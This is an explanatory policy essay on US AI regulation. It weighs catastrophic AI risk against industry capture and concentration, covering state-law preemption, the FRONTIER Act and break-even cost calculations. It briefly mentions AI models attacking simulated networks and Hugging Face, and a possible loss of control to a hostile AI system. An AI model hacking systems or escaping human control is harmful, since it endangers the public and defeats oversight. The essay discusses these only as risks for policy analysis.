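An AI company that warns of catastrophe may be right even if it would benefit from regulation. Its interest is a reason to give its word less weight, but doesn't show that the warning is false. People can check the warning by looking at the evidence themselves or at assessments from people who don't stand to gain from regulation.

Probability theory shows how much to discount it:

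odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral tester would warn of danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 69%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 22%. A warning from a very biased source barely changes the estimate, but it gives no reason to lower it.

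The case for cyber risk doesn't depend on trusting Amodei. The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, watched AI models break into simulated networks. OpenAI had little to gain from confirming that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

Closer scrutiny is fair when only the company has the evidence. For example, outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview on trust, although the company had a good reason to withhold the details. Birhane and co-authors cite research on how AI companies can skew evidence, including by publishing internal studies selectively and obstructing independent ones. Legislators can ask for an outside test before they rely on a company's results.

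It is also fair to consider a company's interests when it helps write a rule, because its warning can be sincere while the details it proposes are self-serving. Someone who accepts that AI could help hackers can still ask why a draft sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or who gets to choose the auditors. The same scrutiny should apply to Andreessen Horowitz, which profits if the start-ups it owns face fewer rules, and to Nvidia when it opposes export controls.

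Eric Miller's op-ed in the Washington Examiner makes one of the harshest cases against Anthropic, but he sets aside the question of Amodei's motives. Legislators can do the same when they check Miller's claims about testing costs and open models against the text of a bill.

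## How have US policymakers weighed the two dangers?

Few US officials have quantified either danger. Most use a rule of thumb to decide which to take seriously first, and politicians who distrust the same companies have reached opposite conclusions.

### Rules of thumb

Vice President JD Vance gave the unproven danger of an AI catastrophe almost no weight, though he never argued that one was improbable. He mainly considered the harm to competition and innovation. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". When a massive incumbent asks for a safety rule, he said, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

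Vance did add that safety concerns don't all "go out the window". Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that this was in some respects a stronger statement than the summit's leaked declaration. He shares Vance's wariness of industry capture but thinks some safety rules are less burdensome than critics believe.

Vance's approach was easier to defend before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security before their statements and actions shifted remarkably. By June the administration was restricting Anthropic's models. Officials remained suspicious of incumbents, whom Ferguson was still accusing in September of wanting barriers to entry, but they could no longer ignore the danger of an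 AI catastrophe.

Supporters of transparency laws want to gather information first. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and Newsom fit that pattern when he vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, would go further. He wants AI laws to fund studies of whether they work and to include sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. California took a year to get from the veto to a much milder law, while Amodei's botnet forecast gave 6 to 12 months' warning.

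Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would act before the evidence is complete. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December. The best argument for such a ban is that Congress can repeal it if it proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo mass deaths or easily take back control from a hostile AI system.

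But the market might not recover when the ban ended. The leaders could keep selling any existing models the ban allowed, while challengers that depend on investors ran out of money. The Civil Aeronautics Board's barrier to new airlines lasted 40 years, though Congress could have removed it at any time. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

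Supporters of the milder FRONTIER Act also want Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The restrictions in the July version of their bill would be easier to reverse. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but that order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

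People who see concentrated private power as the larger danger disagree about whether a government strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies would end up protecting them. Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warned readers of the conservative site Townhall that regulation could cement Big Tech's dominance in AI. Noah, writing two days later in the liberal New Republic, wanted regulation but didn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Josh Hawley, a Republican who has long attacked Big Tech, wants the government to test models before release. On September 15 he and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

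The Trump administration's most consistent argument is that the United States must beat China. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. This argument often appears alongside concern for start-ups, but the two can conflict. If beating China matters most, the government might do best to give the three strongest labs all the chips and electricity they can use, which would entrench them. The race is also a reason to prevent a catastrophe, since an attack on the American power grid would set American AI companies back too.

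### The fight over state laws

Officials had to apply these ideas to actual legislation when they debated whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into a budget bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the opposition, said that states would have to comply or lose their share of $42 billion in federal broadband money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

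According to StateScoop, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, defended the moratorium on state AI regulation by claiming that separate rules in every state would slow the market's growth. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the United States could not beat China while conflicting state rules restricted its companies. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

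The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz had negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she backed out. Cruz himself then urged the Senate to remove the provision, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

The senators who led the fight against the provision were also worried mainly about harms other than catastrophe. Blackburn said it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The coalition that formed around these harms also helped state laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, which California enacted three months later.

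In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recalls. That month, House members wrote to congressional leaders opposing any attempt to revive the moratorium in the annual defense bill, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told officials to:

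- set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- list "onerous" state laws and deny some of the remaining broadband money to the states that have them;
- consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws;
- draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

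The list of exceptions did not include catastrophic risk, though the order allowed officials to add other topics. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Because transparency rules require disclosure, the order could threaten even this light kind of safety law.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute or when an agency acts under power Congress gave it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days and that his group has repeated it at each later step.

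Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the request was a non-binding list of recommendations. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

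Lawsuits can weaken a state law before a court decides them, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI systems, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any judge had decided those cases, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

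### From a ceiling to a floor

A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add to the federal minimum. Over six months in 2026, the main House proposal changed from a ceiling to a floor.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good overall because its preemption was so sweeping.

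The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still have regulated the companies that use AI, protected minors and enforced their general laws. But the barred duties make up most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and Trahan's office named those laws as the preemption's targets.

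Congress did not adopt it. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. On November 19, Trahan published a revision with what she called "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of stronger preemption from all three leading bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

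As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state laws on frontier AI. A federal law that set only minimum standards, leaving states free to exceed them, would still lead to disputes about which law protects people more. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a state law that requires audits and has small fines with a federal law that has large fines and no audits. A company might have to wait for a court to decide which one it must follow.

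### Small firms on both sides

Both camps say they are protecting small firms. In his order, Trump objected that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Vance promised that American law would treat "big tech, little tech and all other developers" equally. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to spare smaller companies. Rep. Scott Franklin's office praised the Frontier Act in *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership* for letting "startups and smaller innovators" compete.

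Trump's complaint makes sense for laws that cover every company. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in revenue must spend $20,000 on lawyers for each state's AI law. Fifty laws would cost it $1 million, a tenth of its revenue, while a single federal law would cost it $20,000.

The complaint is weak against the three frontier laws, which put no duties on most start-ups. Overriding those laws without replacing them would mostly relieve companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That gives some support to Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), which quotes the group's policy counsel calling the June draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

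Frazier objects that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them. The start-ups could be right even if the law doesn't directly apply to them. A bank that buys software from a start-up might demand the same kind of safety documents it gets from OpenAI, and investors might ask whether the company is ready to comply once its revenue passes the threshold. Legislators could learn more by surveying exempt companies about how much they spend because of the law than by relying on either side's claims.

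The July version of the FRONTIER Act handled company size more carefully than the state laws do. It would have required developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit only if they had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous independent assessment would have begun at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The official in charge could have raised these thresholds but not lowered them. This would partly address Sacks's fear that a rule for the leaders will gradually spread to everyone, and it would also prevent an agency captured by the incumbents from extending the rule to their challengers.

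Share prices are another hint about whom investors expect regulation to help. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion fall in technology stocks in the days after the midterms, including a historic loss for the largest companies. If investors had expected Democratic rules to protect those companies from competition, their shares should have held up better. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded and investors may have worried about data centers or taxes instead.

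### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show what someone must believe to support a rule. All its inputs here are illustrative. The rule breaks even when

cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe = yearly cost of the rule ÷ cost of the catastrophe

If the rule costs $20 billion a year in lost competition and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the rule must cut the yearly risk by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile, for example from 3% to 2%. If the rule costs $2 billion a year, it needs to cut the risk by only 0.1 points. An exemption that reduces a rule's cost to a tenth therefore does as much to justify the rule as making it ten times more effective.

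A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the yearly risk at half a percent can't justify the $20 billion rule even if it works perfectly. The table shows the most that would be worth paying to avoid a $2 trillion catastrophe.

| Yearly risk without the rule | Share of the risk the rule removes | Cut in yearly risk | Highest yearly cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 points | $200 million |
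| 1% | 10% | 0.1 points | $2 billion |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5 points | $10 billion |
| 5% | 20% | 1 point | $20 billion |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 points | $50 billion |

People disagree most about the yearly risk. Trump's dismissal of a robot takeover implies a figure near zero, while Christiano's warning of a high risk within three years implies one well above the table's range. The share of that risk a rule would remove is also uncertain. Even a perfect American AI law would do little to stop an attacker who uses a Chinese open-weight model, but a rule on DNA orders could stop that attacker as easily as any other.

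The cost depends on how many competitors fail because of the rule. Sacks would presumably estimate a high cost for a licensing law. An estimate of $2 billion a year is probably far too high for SB 53, which requires almost nothing of challengers.

Legislators must also decide which disasters count as catastrophes. California's definition starts at $1 billion in property damage. A rule that costs $2 billion a year would cost more than it saved even if it prevented one $1 billion disaster every year, so a costly rule is justified only if it prevents much larger disasters.

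The sum leaves out a great deal, including deaths, unless someone assigns them a dollar value. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million, so 100,000 deaths would add $1.3 trillion to the cost of the catastrophe. Many people reject such prices, and cheaper software wouldn't compensate a family that lost someone to an engineered virus.

It also assumes that the yearly cost of lost competition ends when the rule does. If one year under a rule that costs $20 billion a year damages the market for ten years, the full cost is $200 billion, and the rule would have to cut that year's risk by ten percentage points to justify it. A monopoly's lasting effects also go beyond higher prices, because a company without competitors may invent less, and it may become rich enough to block the law that would break it up.

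At the other extreme, a permanent loss of control could cost far more than $2 trillion. If the loss were $200 trillion, the $20 billion rule would break even by cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. Someone could therefore justify almost any rule, including one that creates a monopoly, by assuming a large enough loss. That is a good reason to ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to the worst case.

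The July FRONTIER Act would have required a version of this calculation. It defined adequate safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Government-licensed private verifiers would have judged whether the largest developers met that standard. They would have had to weigh medical advances against a small chance of mass deaths, with no agreed figure for either. The bill's summary does not mention competition as a factor.

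### Does competition make a catastrophe more likely?

The calculation assumes that a rule reduces the risk and that losing competitors is purely harmful. But the number of competitors can also change the risk.

Competition can lead labs to cut corners on safety. A lab that spends two extra months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, but most of the people the testing protects are not its customers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety, and found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely. The labs say they face a prisoner's dilemma, which involves the same incentives. On this view, a rule might prevent a catastrophe partly by driving out a few competitors.

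Concentration is also dangerous because when many organizations depend on one supplier, its mistakes affect all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If most hospitals and banks ran on a single AI model, one hidden flaw could expose them all to the same attacker.

Suppose four racing labs each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Without a race, a monopolist might be more careful and have a 0.5% chance. An accident would be about one-eighth as likely, but the public would be worse off if it did more than eight times as much damage because everyone used the same model. The monopolist also might not be more careful. Competition lets customers leave a company with a bad safety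 record, and rival labs can find flaws in one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

Some people consider concentrated control a catastrophe in itself. Frazier notes that Amodei's own writing lists concentration of power among the main risks, and that costly or vague safety standards could worsen that risk by favoring incumbents. In Paris, Vance worried about "massive players" using AI to censor people or control their thoughts. A small group that controlled the only advanced models could also use them for surveillance or to rig an election, and people would have no competing model to help them resist.

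Government can also abuse a concentrated industry, because a president can pressure a few companies more easily than many. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call the White House's informal deals with AI companies "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Large companies can also influence the president, through access that few start-up founders could get. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

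More competition can make AI development safer or more dangerous, so legislators have to consider what the companies compete on. If every leading lab must run the same safety tests, none loses ground to its closest rivals by running them, and no company has to leave the market. The leading labs would still lose some ground to trailing companies that are exempt. As those companies got closer, the leaders would have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to ask Congress to narrow the exemption.
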